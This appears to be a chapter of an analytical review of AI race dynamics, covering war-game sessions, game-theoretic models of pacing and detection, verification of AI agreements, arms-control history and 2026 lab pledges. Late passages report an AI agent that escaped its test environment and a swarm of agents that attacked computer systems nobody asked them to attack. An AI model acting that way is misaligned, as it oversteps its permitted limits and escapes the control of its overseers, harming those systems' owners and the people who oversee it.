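Role-play exercises include some of the uncertainty that the other experiments leave out. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) reviews 43 sessions of the game Intelligence Rising, held between 2020 and 2024. Teams play the United States, China and large technology companies. Each turn, they divide their research effort among projects and make up their own policies, some of them in secret. A facilitator then decides what happens. At least 39 sessions included people who worked in AI development or governance or were training to do so.

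In the games, companies almost always raced each other when research was public, and they often stressed safety to governments while neglecting it themselves. They usually sided with their own country. The losing side often turned to military action to stop the winner from deploying its system. Teams constantly stole each other's research, and one company signed a treaty to hold back but secretly carried on.

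Cooperation usually happened only when governments took control of their companies or partnered with them. If the two governments waited until the end to negotiate, they usually failed to agree on terms, and players often broke hasty agreements within minutes. Players got the best results when they recognised the danger early, built trust over several years of game time and agreed on strict verification. Even then, a dice roll usually decided whether the final AI system was safe.

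Gruetzemacher and colleagues say that running the game made them more willing to accept a Chinese victory, provided that an agreement protected the independence of Western states. They came to see such guarantees, for both democratic and non-democratic governments, as critical to success. A credible guarantee raises the payoff S, and the first section showed that raising S can lower the trust threshold more than increasing the rewards for cooperation.

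As evidence about governments, though, the sessions have serious weaknesses. The findings come from the recollections of three facilitators who helped design the game, whose rulings shaped every story, and who filled in record forms for only 17 of the 43 sessions. They also designed the game so that companies would race ahead unless governments acted, so it is no surprise that governments struggled to keep up. Players who know that a session is about to finish have little reason to keep a promise, whereas real governments usually expect to deal with each other again. The exercises are useful for finding ways an agreement might break down, such as secret research after a treaty, but not for estimating how likely each one is.

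### The missing test of larger rewards for restraint

None of these four studies raised the payoff from mutual restraint above the payoff from winning alone while keeping everything else the same. In the two-company race, the payoff from mutual restraint (R) stayed at 59 and only the risk changed, which lowered the payoffs from winning alone (T) and from mutual racing (P). Brandts and Cooper raised the reward for cooperation in their weakest-link experiment, but their players were already in an assurance game.

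A small change to the online race would provide the missing test. With the maximum risk at 10%, the experimenters could pay each company a bonus of 100 points, or £2, if neither had made an unsafe choice. R would rise from 59 to 159, above T at 109, and the deadlock would become an assurance game with a trust threshold of 53%. The bonus would also remove the temptation to win by half a step, because a single unsafe choice would forfeit it. A bonus of 500 points would lower the threshold to 11%. If people raced just as often with the large bonus as with the small one, that would be evidence against the idea that very large shared gains make restraint easier.

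## Restraint over time, detection and the threat of renewed racing

In the online race between two companies, players often responded to an unsafe choice by making one themselves. As in Skyrms's repeated game, a developer may hold back if it expects its rival to respond to cheating by racing, and that expectation can turn a prisoner's dilemma into an assurance game. How well this works depends on how quickly each side notices that the other has sped up.

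### A race with many rounds

In Abraham and colleagues' one-shot model, a country gains by racing alone if the value of speed, v, is greater than the shared cost, c. They extend this model to multiple rounds. In each round, both countries choose a pace, and AGI arrives with probability y. If it arrives, the countries get the one-shot payoffs and the race ends. If it doesn't, each earns an interim return on the AI it has so far, and they choose again.

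If each country had to pick one pace for the whole race, mutual restraint would be an equilibrium when

y(v − c) < (1 − y)(C − F),

where C is a country's interim return per round when both restrain and F its return when it races alone. With equal interim returns, this is the old condition that c must be greater than v.

Countries that can react to each other do better. Suppose each restrains until the other races, and then races until AGI arrives, a strategy known as a grim trigger. With equal interim returns, a cheat gains v only if AGI arrives in the single round before its rival reacts, but it bears c whenever AGI arrives. Mutual restraint is then an equilibrium when

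c > yv.

In the earlier example of a prisoner's dilemma, v was 16 and c was 10. If AGI has a 10% chance of arriving in each round, the choice between a grim trigger and constant racing has these payoffs:

| Race | R | T | S | P | Game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One round | 60 | 66 | 34 | 50 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| Many rounds | 60 | 51.6 | 48.4 | 50 | Assurance game |

The trust threshold in the longer race is yv/c, or 16%.

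Interim returns can undo this. With a 10% chance per round, the countries expect nine rounds of interim returns before AGI arrives. If racing yielded just one point more per round than mutual restraint, whether one country raced or both, those nine points would offset most of the shared loss and cheating would again be the better choice. Abraham and colleagues conclude that when AGI is far off, cooperation depends mainly on whether mutual restraint yields higher interim returns than mutual racing.

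The threat is also weaker than the formula suggests, because a country that returns to racing to punish a cheater loses 10 points too. After one side has cheated, both would gain by forgiving and resuming restraint, and a country that expects forgiveness has less reason not to cheat.

### Why a decisive breakthrough weakens the threat

Players who expect to interact indefinitely can sustain cooperation if they care enough about the future. Abraham and colleagues point out that this standard result doesn't fit AGI, which arrives once and ends the game, leaving rivals no chance to punish a player who won by cheating.

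Restraint depends on the chance that AGI arrives before the rival reacts. In the example, restraint fails if that chance is above c/v, or 62.5%. If a country needs five rounds to notice cheating instead of one, the trust threshold rises from 16% to 66%. At nine rounds the threshold is 98%, and at ten no amount of trust is enough.

Restraint would be even harder to sustain if the countries knew the date of the breakthrough. If v is greater than c and both countries know which round will be the last, both race in that round because they have no future restraint to protect. That leaves them nothing to protect in the round before, so they race then too, and the same reasoning extends back to the first round. A grim trigger can therefore restrain countries that expect AGI at some uncertain time, but it may fail as the date becomes easier to predict.

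### Keeping pace with a moving safety threshold

*Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models a race between two profit-maximising firms. Each firm chooses a development speed from 0 (pausing) to 1 (racing) and can change it at any moment. A safety threshold, which represents progress in alignment research and in institutions, advances at a constant speed g between 0 and 1. A firm paces when it develops at speed g, so that its capability stays level with the threshold.

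A disaster can happen only while the more capable firm is above the threshold. The hazard, meaning the probability of a disaster per unit of time, grows with the firm's distance above the threshold. A disaster permanently ends both firms' profits. A pause doesn't remove the danger immediately, because existing models stay above the threshold until safety catches up.

The results depend on these quantities:

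- α is the rate at which a firm's profit grows with its own capability.
- β is the rate at which its profit shrinks as its rival's capability grows. It is smaller than α, so both firms gain when both advance equally.
- r is the rate at which firms discount future profits.
- The effective hazard is the constant hazard that would make endless racing from the threshold worth as much to the firms as it is under the real, rising hazard.

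Fudenberg and Koh then find three regions. The last column uses α = 2, β = 1 and g = 0.5.

| Effective hazard | Possible equilibria | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Below (1 − g)(α − β) | Racing only | Below 0.5 |
| Between the cutoffs | Racing and pacing | 0.5 to 1.0 |
| Above (1 − g)α | Pacing only | Above 1.0 |

The lower cutoff is the extra profit growth both firms get when both race rather than pace. If the hazard is lower than this, both earn more by racing, as in deadlock. The upper cutoff is the growth one firm gives up by slowing to the safe speed while its rival keeps racing. If the hazard is higher than this, a firm that is slightly ahead gains by pacing for a while even against a rival that never slows, because the period without danger is worth more than the lead it loses.

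Firms' ability to react to each other accounts for much of this cooperation. Suppose each firm had to choose once between pacing forever and racing forever, with r at 3 and a constant hazard of 0.9 above the threshold. The payoffs would form a prisoner's dilemma, with T at 0.417, R at 0.400, P at 0.345 and S at 0.256. With a constant hazard, the one-time choice is a prisoner's dilemma throughout the middle region. When firms can watch each other and respond, pacing becomes an equilibrium in that region alongside racing.

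Fudenberg and Koh also show that if the hazard never exceeds the upper cutoff, firms can sustain permanent pacing by threatening to race forever after any departure, exactly when both prefer permanent pacing to permanent racing. The result holds for a wide range of profit functions, but it assumes that each firm sees the other's progress immediately.

### What it costs to slow down alone

One example has an effective hazard of 0.9, which is in the middle region. The leading firm starts on the safety threshold with a capability of 0.20, and its rival starts at 0.10. The leader considers slowing to the safe speed while the rival races to catch up.

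If the leader slows down and the rival keeps racing after catching up, the leader will have to race again too. The leader then gets a short safe period but loses its lead, and its payoff is 0.3396 per unit of its initial profit. Racing from the start would give it 0.3448, so it does better not to slow down. If the rival instead paces once the two are level, slowing down gives the leader about 0.370.

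The possible loss is therefore much smaller than the possible gain. The leader should slow down if it thinks the rival is more than about 17% likely to do the same. But a leader that is sure its rival will never slow down does best to race, so racing remains an equilibrium.

### What makes pacing easier

Faster safety progress lowers both cutoffs, because firms then give up less growth by pacing. If g rises from 0.5 to 0.8, the cutoffs fall from 0.5 and 1.0 to 0.2 and 0.4. Greater danger raises the effective hazard. So does more patience if the hazard grows during the race, because patient firms give more weight to the dangerous later years.

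As found earlier, safety research can bring a race back by making a solo win less dangerous. Research that lowers the hazard at a given distance above the threshold has that effect here too. Research that moves the threshold forward helps prevent a race, because both firms can then grow faster without danger.

The firms in this model care only about their own profits, so their choices may be bad for everyone else. The unit of time is arbitrary, but if firms discount profits at 30% a year, one unit in the example is ten years and the cutoffs are hazards of 5% and 10% a year. At a constant hazard of 4% a year, neither firm would agree to pace permanently, even though a century of racing would have a 98% chance of ending in disaster. Cooperation can also be dangerous, because both firms sometimes earn more by taking turns at risky development than by pacing.

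### Hidden models and the longest tolerable lag

AI companies use models internally before they release them. Fudenberg and Koh add a fixed lag, L, between building a model and deploying it, and assume that rivals see the model only when it is deployed. A firm that secretly races while its rival paces gains a lead of (1 − g)L before the rival can respond. The rival may then race too, but it can't close the gap.

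Below the lower cutoff, no lag is short enough to sustain pacing, and above the upper one, pacing survives any lag. In between, as long as the hazard always stays below the upper cutoff, pacing survives only up to a maximum lag. With the example's other settings, a constant hazard and ten years to the unit, their formula gives these limits:

| Hazard per year | Longest lag at which pacing survives |
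|---|---|
| 5% | None |
| 6% | 11 months |
| 7% | 2.0 years |
| 8% | 3.5 years |
| 9% | 6.1 years |
| 10% | No limit |

These lags are long partly because a firm's own progress raises its profits by only about 20% a year in the example. A firm whose profits could grow much faster would gain more from the same period of secret racing. The exact figures matter less than the pattern that even a short period of secrecy can destroy pacing when firms only slightly prefer pacing to racing.

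Fudenberg and Koh conclude that firms may benefit from committing to reveal internal progress. They suggest having an outside evaluator, such as the research organisation METR, work inside the company. Their model assumes that disclosure itself does a firm no harm, but real developers have secrets to protect.

### When faster detection backfires

The companion paper *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) studies detection speed in a race where stopping is permanent. When one firm stops, its rival learns of it after a random delay. The danger comes from pushing the technology further, so the danger ends when both firms have stopped.

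In the main example, if time is counted in years, racing has a 63% chance of causing disaster within a year. Endless racing is an equilibrium if news that a racer has stopped takes more than 15 years to arrive on average. If the news arrives sooner, every equilibrium eventually ends the race. The danger is so great that even slow monitoring is enough to rule out endless racing. If the chance of disaster within a year were 45%, the threshold would be seven years instead of 15.

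Doubts about the rival change this result. Suppose each firm thinks there is only an 8% chance that the other is the kind that would ever stop. Their formulas then imply:

| Average delay | Outcome |
|---|---|
| 3 years | Both may stop at once, or both may race forever |
| 1 year | Both race until disaster |
| 6 months | A firm does better to stop first than to race forever |

With a delay of one year, a firm loses little by waiting for proof that its rival has stopped, so each firm prefers to wait, and neither stops. With a delay of six months, a firm that stops first can expect a willing rival to follow soon enough to make the risk worthwhile. Even then, the paper's bound allows up to a 97% chance that two willing firms never stop. The harmful middle range disappears once each firm thinks the other is more than about 12% likely to be willing, so the problem arises only when the firms distrust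 each other almost completely.

According to the paper, greater danger can also prolong the race. If a technology stays dangerous after development stops, a uniformly higher risk leaves firms with less future profit to protect. Firms are then deterred by how quickly the danger grows with further progress.

### Why verification need not be perfect

At Davos in January 2026, Google DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, said he thought he would advocate a pause if he knew every competitor would pause too. Fudenberg and Koh quote Dario Amodei, who agreed but said an enforceable agreement to slow down would be very hard to reach. How good would the enforcement have to be?

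Let d be the chance that monitoring catches a cheat early enough for its rival to respond, so that both end up with P, the payoff from a mutual race. A developer that restrains against a racer then expects dP + (1 − d)S instead of S, and one that tries to race alone expects dP + (1 − d)T instead of T. Monitoring therefore protects the honest side and makes cheating less tempting at the same time. These are the trust thresholds for the first section's prisoner's dilemma and assurance game, and for the assurance game with S lowered from 0 to −7:

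| Chance of catching a cheat in time | Prisoner's dilemma | Assurance game | Assurance game, S = −7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | No trust is enough | 67% | 90% |
| 50% | No trust is enough | 33% | 69% |
| 80% | 40% | 13% | 41% |
| 90% | 20% | 7% | 24% |
| 95% | 10% | 3% | 13% |

Monitoring turns the prisoner's dilemma into an assurance game once the chance of detection, d, exceeds (T − R)/(T − P), which is 50% here. That figure is always below 100% because both sides prefer mutual restraint to a mutual race. Larger shared gains can replace some of the monitoring. Without any monitoring, raising R from 5 to 20 would lower the threshold in the last column from 90% to 36%, a slightly larger drop than an 80% chance of detection produces with R at 5.

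*The Manhattan Trap* suggests that the main role of verification might be to create initial trust, which would then reinforce itself. This is plausible if the game is an assurance game. If it is a prisoner's dilemma in which only the fear of getting caught deters the parties from defecting, monitoring has to continue for as long as the agreement does.

False alarms can also end restraint. If monitors had a 5% chance each year of wrongly reporting a violation, and each report set off a grim trigger, restraint between two honest developers would last 20 years on average. An agreement therefore needs a way to investigate a suspicion before anyone starts to race.

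### Seeing enough without seeing too much

States rarely agree to limit their weapons, which is surprising given that imperfect monitoring can be enough. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, attribute this to a tradeoff between transparency and security. Inspectors must see enough to catch cheating, but what they see may also help their government attack or outcompete the inspected state. In their model, a deal is always possible if inspections reveal only whether a state is cheating, however tempting it is to cheat, but if inspections reveal too much more than that, no level of inspection satisfies both sides.

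Iraq had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction by 1996, yet it obstructed the most intrusive inspections. Coe and Vaynman argue that it feared the United States would use the inspections to help overthrow Saddam Hussein. Between the world wars, the great powers limited large warships, which spies could count, but not armies or air forces, where limits would have required inspections. Most Cold War agreements likewise covered weapons that each side could monitor from outside.

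In a 2026 book, Vaynman adds that political change inside a state can make an agreement possible. Rivals that relied on informal understandings may then hedge with a lightly monitored treaty, while those that expected deception may take a calculated risk on intensive verification.

The tradeoff is harsh for AI, because inspectors who can examine a data centre closely may learn how to steal its models or where to bomb it. *The Manhattan Trap* takes two tests from *Dual Use Deception*, Vaynman and Volpe's 2023 study of how civilian uses affect arms control: how easily inspectors can tell military from civilian uses, and how deeply the technology has spread through a country's army and economy. It concludes that controls on AI in general would probably fail both tests, but that controls on superintelligence could pass, especially if states kept the largest training clusters away from military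 computing. It concedes in a footnote that training spread across many sites, or needing far fewer chips, could change this.

### What monitors of AI could check today

Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, divide the task in two. Monitors must check that known data centres do only what their owners declare, and that nobody has hidden ones. The paper describes six largely independent ways to gather evidence:

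- security features built into AI chips
- devices that intercept data passing between chips
- sensors that measure power use and similar signals
- protection and rewards for whistleblowers
- interviews with staff
- national intelligence

The last three need little new technology, but their reliability depends on people's loyalties and how well they lie. Baker and colleagues expect that states could get around the technical methods until research makes substantial progress.

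Some of that research tries to reduce the tradeoff. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes recording a timestamped digital fingerprint of all data entering or leaving a data centre, so that the owner could later show that its declared work matches the fingerprints. This would help only with data centres that monitors already know about.

Hidden data centers are harder to detect. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) find in *How to Catch a GPU* that satellites can usually spot a site with the computing power of 10,000 Nvidia H100 chips, because it uses about 10 megawatts and needs unusually large cooling equipment for its size. A site a tenth as large can look like a hospital or hotel, and one with 100 chips fits in a shipping container. But if a state tries to hide its chips, monitors can't rule out secret sites with 10,000 to 100,000 of them. The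 10,000 figure rests on a single public analysis, and intelligence agencies may be able to do better.

States might also try to hide data centers in unusual places. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) examines underwater sites, though it is unclear whether anyone could build one large enough to train leading models.

How soon monitors must find a hidden site depends on what the agreement forbids. Four proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare would ban training runs above limits ranging from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ operations. If each chip performs about 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, a secret site with 10,000 chips would pass the lowest limit in three days, a limit of 10²⁵ in a month and the highest in eight years. A high limit gives monitors much more time to detect a violation, but it also lets every developer train larger models openly. As better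 methods reduce the computing power that a dangerous system needs, negotiators would have to lower the limit, and monitors would have less time to find smaller sites.

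## Small reciprocal steps and conditional commitments

Monitoring lets each side respond to cheating, but one side still has to slow down first. A rival that sees a developer slow down will follow in an assurance game but race ahead in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma. A developer thinking of slowing down first therefore needs to know which game its rival is playing, but usually doesn't know.

### Moving first against an unknown rival

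Suppose the first mover has the assurance payoffs R = 5, T = 4, S = 0 and P = 2. With probability q its rival is peaceful, meaning that it has the same payoffs. Otherwise the rival is aggressive. It values mutual restraint at only 3 and would rather win alone. If the first mover races, either kind of rival races too, and the first mover gets P. If it restrains, it gets R from a peaceful rival and S from an aggressive one. Restraint is the better choice when

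q > (P − S) / (R − S).

| Payoffs | Trust needed if both choose at once | Trust needed to move first |
|---|---|---|
| R = 5, S = 0 | 67% | 40% |
| R = 20, S = 0 | 11% | 10% |
| R = 5, S = −7 | 90% | 75% |

A developer needs less trust in its rival to hold back when it moves first than when both choose at once. When both choose at once, racing is attractive partly because the rival might hold back, which would give the racing developer T − P more than if both raced. A developer that moves first and races openly can't hope for this gain, because its rival will see it racing and race too.

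The two columns also measure different kinds of trust. The first covers trust that the rival won't race for any reason, including fear of the other side. The second covers only trust in what the rival wants, because a peaceful rival that has already seen the other side hold back has no reason to race out of fear. A visible first move therefore removes each side's worry that the other doubts its intentions, which can lead even two peaceful sides to race. This works only if the first mover can't secretly start racing again afterwards.

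In the last row, where being left behind means being dominated, a first mover still needs to be 75% sure that its rival will reciprocate, and few governments are that sure of a rival.

### Ten steps instead of one

The first mover can risk less by dividing its restraint into steps. Suppose there are ten equal steps, each with a tenth of the original payoffs (with S at 0). At each step the first mover decides whether to restrain, and the rival sees this decision before making its own. If the rival ever cheats, both race for all the remaining steps. The first mover then risks 0.2 at each step instead of 2 in a single move.

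An aggressive rival that cheats at the fifth step gets 0.4 instead of 0.3, but it gives up 0.1 at each of the five remaining steps, so it does better to wait. It is certain to cheat only at the tenth step, when there are no later gains to lose. A first mover that is at least 40% sure its rival is not aggressive should take all ten steps. If the rival turns out to be aggressive, the first mover ends with 4.5, compared with 0 from a single all-or-nothing move and 2 from a race.

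Much less trust is enough to begin. Kreps, Milgrom and colleagues showed in *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma* (1982) that a small doubt about a player's type can sustain cooperation through most of a long game. Here each additional step multiplies the required trust by 0.4:

| Steps remaining | Trust needed to take the next one |
|---|---|
| 1 | 40% |
| 2 | 16% |
| 3 | 6.4% |
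| 5 | 1.0% |
| 10 | 0.01% |

If the first mover thinks there is a 10% chance that its rival is peaceful, it can expect even an aggressive rival to match the first seven steps, because cheating would reveal that the rival is aggressive while most of the gains are still to come. From the eighth step on, an aggressive rival may cheat.

Small reciprocal steps don't work if the first mover is certain that its rival is aggressive. Restraint then unravels from the last step back to the first, as it does in a race with a known end date.

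A decisive last step does similar damage even when there is some trust. Suppose that being cheated at the tenth step means domination, so that S at that step is −7. The first mover then needs to be 96% sure that it won't be cheated before it takes that step. If its trust started at 50%, nine matched steps would have to raise it to 96%, which they can do only if aggressive rivals usually cheat before the tenth. In equilibrium, about 96% of them cheat at the ninth step. If trust started at 30%, the cheating begins at the eighth. Even two peaceful sides that complete nine steps are only just willing to take the tenth.

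An AI race may well have a last step of this kind, if the first superintelligence settles the contest. Negotiators could try to break that step up too, for instance by limiting how much more capable each new model may be than the one before. This is possible only if capability grows smoothly, which people who expect a sudden leap deny.

### Osgood's plan and its laboratory tests

During the Cold War, the psychologist Charles Osgood proposed a practical version of this in *An Alternative to War or Surrender* (1962), which he called graduated and reciprocated initiatives in tension reduction, or GRIT. One side announces a small conciliatory act as part of a wider effort to reduce tension, invites the other side to reciprocate, and carries out the act on schedule even if the other side has promised nothing. It keeps enough weapons to stay safe, and if the other side tries to exploit it, it imposes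 a limited penalty and then returns to conciliation. If the other side reciprocates, the next step can be larger.

GRIT differs from matching a rival's moves because the side using it keeps going for a while without an answer.

In *Trust Development, the GRIT Proposal, and the Effects of Conciliatory Acts on Conflict and Cooperation* (1978), Svenn Lindskold reviewed the experiments and found support for most of Osgood's rules. In his own studies, students usually played a prisoner's dilemma against a programmed opponent. They cooperated more when the opponent announced its cooperative moves and then made them than when it only matched their moves. Plous's experiment with misread preferences, described earlier, supports the same conclusion. But none of these players could lose everything in one round, so the experiments provide little evidence about a first step that might be fatal.

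### Concessions that an aggressive rival would not make

Osgood wanted the early steps to be safe. Andrew Kydd, a political scientist, identified a problem with this in *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation* (2000). If a concession requires little sacrifice, an aggressive state will make it too, to lull its rival, so the concession isn't evidence of peaceful aims. To be reassuring, a concession must require a sacrifice that a peaceful state would accept but an aggressive state would not.

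The payoffs above show roughly how large a concession should be. Suppose a state's rival will race unless a concession persuades it to restrain. If the rival restrains, an aggressive state gets 4 instead of 2 by racing alone, so it would give up as much as 2 to persuade the rival. A peaceful state gets 5 instead of 2 by restraining too, so it would give up as much as 3. A concession therefore distinguishes a peaceful state from an aggressive one only if it lowers the state's payoff by between 2 and 3.

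Large shared gains widen this range. If a peaceful state values mutual restraint at 20, it would accept a loss of up to 18, so it has much more room to show that it is peaceful. The trust threshold doesn't capture this benefit of abundance. But if an aggressive state values winning alone at 10, it would accept a loss of up to 8 for the chance, so it would copy any concession that a peaceful state with R at 5 would be willing to make.

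Kydd applied the model to the end of the Cold War. In December 1988 Mikhail Gorbachev announced that the Soviet Union would cut its forces by 500,000 troops and withdraw tank divisions from Eastern Europe. A government that planned to attack would have been foolish to do this, and Western governments came to trust him. But the Soviet economy was failing, so the cuts may have been less of a sacrifice than they looked.

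### Starting small

Small steps can still reveal an impatient rival's aims. Joel Watson showed in *Starting Small and Commitment* (2002) that two partners who both want to cooperate can build a relationship, no matter how pessimistic they are at first, if they start small enough and let the stakes grow. Partners who mean to cheat do so early, when little is at risk.

The stakes must grow slowly enough that an aggressive rival gains more by cheating now than by waiting to cheat later. With the payoffs used here, it gains 2 more than in a mutual race by cheating and 1 more by cooperating, both multiplied by the stakes. If it values the next step only 40% as much as this one, it will cheat immediately when the stakes rise by less than 25% a step. If it values the next step more than half as much, it will wait even when the stakes stay the same. Such a patient rival does no harm if the relationship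 never ends, because it cooperates as long as there is more to gain. It is dangerous when the steps lead up to a prize worth waiting for, and a government set on building superintelligence first would probably be patient.

Experiments support starting small. Andreoni and Samuelson (2006), in *Building Rational Cooperation*, had people play a prisoner's dilemma twice with the same partner and varied how a fixed total was divided between the two rounds. People cooperated most when the second round held the larger share. Ye, Zheng and colleagues (2020), in *One Step at a Time*, used a weakest-link game with groups of four. Groups whose stakes rose gradually did better at the highest stakes than groups that started there or groups that started low and then jumped. Weber had found something similar with groups that grew by adding members.

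### Kennedy's test ban, 1963

On 10 June 1963 President Kennedy announced that the United States would not test nuclear weapons in the atmosphere as long as other states did not. Soviet newspapers printed the speech in full. Within two weeks the two governments agreed to set up a hot line, and eight weeks after the speech they signed a treaty with Britain that banned tests everywhere except underground. Amitai Etzioni described the sequence in *The Kennedy Experiment* (1967) as close to a real trial of Osgood's ideas.

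By Kydd's standard, the first step proved little. Both countries had just completed large series of tests, the pledge lapsed if anyone else tested, and both could go on testing underground. The pledge's strength was that other countries could detect a breach from the fallout of an explosion in the atmosphere. The negotiators left out underground tests largely because they could not agree on inspections. Khrushchev also announced that the Soviet Union would stop producing strategic bombers, but the Americans had no way to check whether it did.

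Watching for explosions can miss preparations for new tests. The Soviet Union joined an earlier, informal halt to nuclear testing in 1958, then broke it in September 1961 with a long series of tests that it must have prepared while the halt was still in force.

Other causes may explain the thaw of 1963. The Cuban missile crisis had frightened both governments eight months earlier, and Moscow was quarrelling openly with Beijing. The thaw also did not stop the arms race. The United States and the Soviet Union moved their nuclear tests underground, and the Soviet Union spent the rest of the decade building missiles.

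### The withdrawals of 1991

On 27 September 1991 President George H. W. Bush announced that the United States would destroy its nuclear artillery shells and the warheads of its short-range ground-launched missiles, and would remove tactical nuclear weapons from its surface ships and attack submarines. He invited the Soviet Union to do the same, but made most of the cuts without waiting for an answer. Mikhail Gorbachev replied eight days later by announcing similar cuts, and Boris Yeltsin confirmed and extended them for Russia in January 1992.

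These Presidential Nuclear Initiatives removed thousands of weapons from service in far less time than a treaty would have taken to negotiate. They were larger than the small first steps Osgood proposed, but neither side agreed to verification. In 2004 an American official, Stephen Rademaker, said there was considerable concern that Russia had not fully kept its promises, which Russia denied. Outsiders still can't say how many of the warheads Russia destroyed.

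The reciprocal nuclear cuts that Bush and Gorbachev made in 1991 are weak evidence that concessions create trust, since much of the trust already existed. Susan Koch's history *The Presidential Nuclear Initiatives of 1991–1992* (2012) describes Washington's fear, after the failed Moscow coup of August 1991, that a disintegrating Soviet Union might lose control of its weapons. Bush wanted Soviet warheads back in secure storage whether or not Gorbachev's intentions were good. Many of the American weapons had also lost their purpose once Germany was reunited and the Warsaw Pact had dissolved. The two governments shared a danger that neither could reduce alone, and each gave up something it hardly needed. Rival AI developers may also share a danger, but they would have to give up what they most want.

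### Promises to slow down if others do

In 2026 American AI companies and their staff began to make offers of their own:

| Who and when | What they promise | On what condition | How a breach would be seen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, June | To slow down or pause | Other leading developers verifiably do the same | No agreed method yet |
| Employees of AI companies, July | Nothing; they ask governments for tools to control the pace | None | Does not apply |
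| Anthropic, September | To give outside evaluators access like an employee's | None | The evaluators would report it |
| Six companies and the White House, September | Internal controls, audits and board oversight | None; the accord is voluntary | Through the audits |
| OpenAI, November | To respect shared limits on capability | Other laboratories agree | OpenAI names no checker |

Anthropic made its June offer in an essay on AI that designs its own successor. According to *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026), the offer required several well-resourced laboratories in several countries to stop on the same terms, and each had to be able to verify that the others had stopped. They would also have to agree on what would start a pause, what would end it and who would judge. Anthropic argued that a pause by one company would only change which company was in the lead.

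A pledge that takes effect only once everyone has signed protects each developer that signs it. The developer gets R (mutual restraint) if the others sign and P (a mutual race) if they don't, so it never ends up with S (restraint while others race). Even an aggressive developer would sign, because it values mutual restraint at 3 and a mutual race at 2, but it would then look for a way to cheat. Signing therefore reveals little about a developer's aims, and the pledge depends on monitoring to catch cheating. It also needs a date or mechanism that brings it into force, because otherwise everyone can make the offer and keep racing. Laboratories kept racing after a 2023 open letter called for all of them to pause for six months.

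Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes a situation in which any lab that slows down alone ends up worse off. That is also true in an assurance game, where the payoff from cooperating alone (S) is also below the payoff from mutual defection (P). If the companies would stop once the others did, as Anthropic says it expects to, they are in an assurance game and the headline is wrong to call it a prisoner's dilemma.

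The July statement *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) was signed by 1,171 employees of leading AI companies, including OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan. It asked the American government to support an international effort to build the tools for pacing automated AI development. John Schulman, chief scientist of Thinking Machines, signed because it "helps establish common knowledge" that developers may need to coordinate. A public list does this better than private conversations, as is also true of public findings about the danger. But most signatories don't decide how fast their employers build.

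Anthropic's chief executive went further two months later. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argued that AI had begun to speed up its own development, and cited an incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack. He feared that a more capable swarm could take over much of the internet within 6 to 12 months. He used "pacing" to mean giving companies time to make each model safe, without halting training. He thought an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk.

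His plan has three steps. First, companies bring in evaluators from outside organisations such as METR, who check safety commitments and report incidents. Companies in democracies then agree on common standards and limits, with government help. Finally, the democracies seek an agreement with China and other authoritarian states.

Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for anyone. This fits Osgood's rules closely, because the company announced the step in advance and invites others to follow, and they can check that it happened. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, reported in November that evaluators had started work. The step also comes nearest to passing Kydd's test, because a company that planned to race in secret would lose far more by letting METR in than one that meant to keep its word. But the step doesn't limit how fast Anthropic builds, since the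 evaluators monitor only how carefully it does so.

The second essay proposed laws that would include limits on how fast AI can improve itself. Amodei still rejected a full pause as infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. He also wants the United States to keep its limits on chip exports while it talks to China. China, which has already begun such talks, could see this position as an offer of restraint from a side that intends to stay ahead.

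The White House accord of 29 September commits companies to less, and a company can keep every promise in it and still race. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes voluntary commitments on controls within each company. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up the terms as pressing ahead, projecting optimism and self-policing.

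### Limits that need a measure

On 30 November, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* that laboratories agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. The limits would loosen as safety methods improve, and a laboratory would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each one. Constantin (2026) points out in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that they did not say where the first limit should be, who would check, or what would happen to a laboratory that broke the rules. Altman and Brockman did say that OpenAI had paused training and testing of its most capable models in September after an agent escaped its test environment, and that the pause had put the company at a real competitive disadvantage. Such a pause is better evidence of willingness to hold back than a proposal is,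 although OpenAI also had its own reasons to stop and find out what had gone wrong.

The proposed measure is perplexity, or pretraining loss, which shows how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training; lower values are better. Pachocki suggested it on 22 November and published OpenAI's figures, including one for an unreleased model, though he acknowledged that this showed competitors where the company stood. Kaplan (2026) answered on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, "responding in kind" with Anthropic's figures.

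The two disclosures came twelve days apart, and the exchange resembles the early steps of GRIT. Each company revealed something valuable and could not take it back. According to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese report, Anthropic's charts included three unreleased models from August, September and November, the last of them well ahead of anything the company sells. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, this kind of hidden progress makes pacing harder to sustain. The disclosures shorten the time a company can hide its progress from a rival, but neither company has yet slowed down in return for the other's disclosure.

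Kaplan welcomed the idea of a limit but doubted that perplexity was the right measure. 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026) reports his three objections. Perplexity doesn't capture what a model learns during reinforcement learning, the second stage of training, in which it practises tasks and receives rewards. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 have almost the same loss, but score 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's own index of ability. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than o3 but scores 137 to o3's 149, so a perplexity limit would have stopped the weaker model first.

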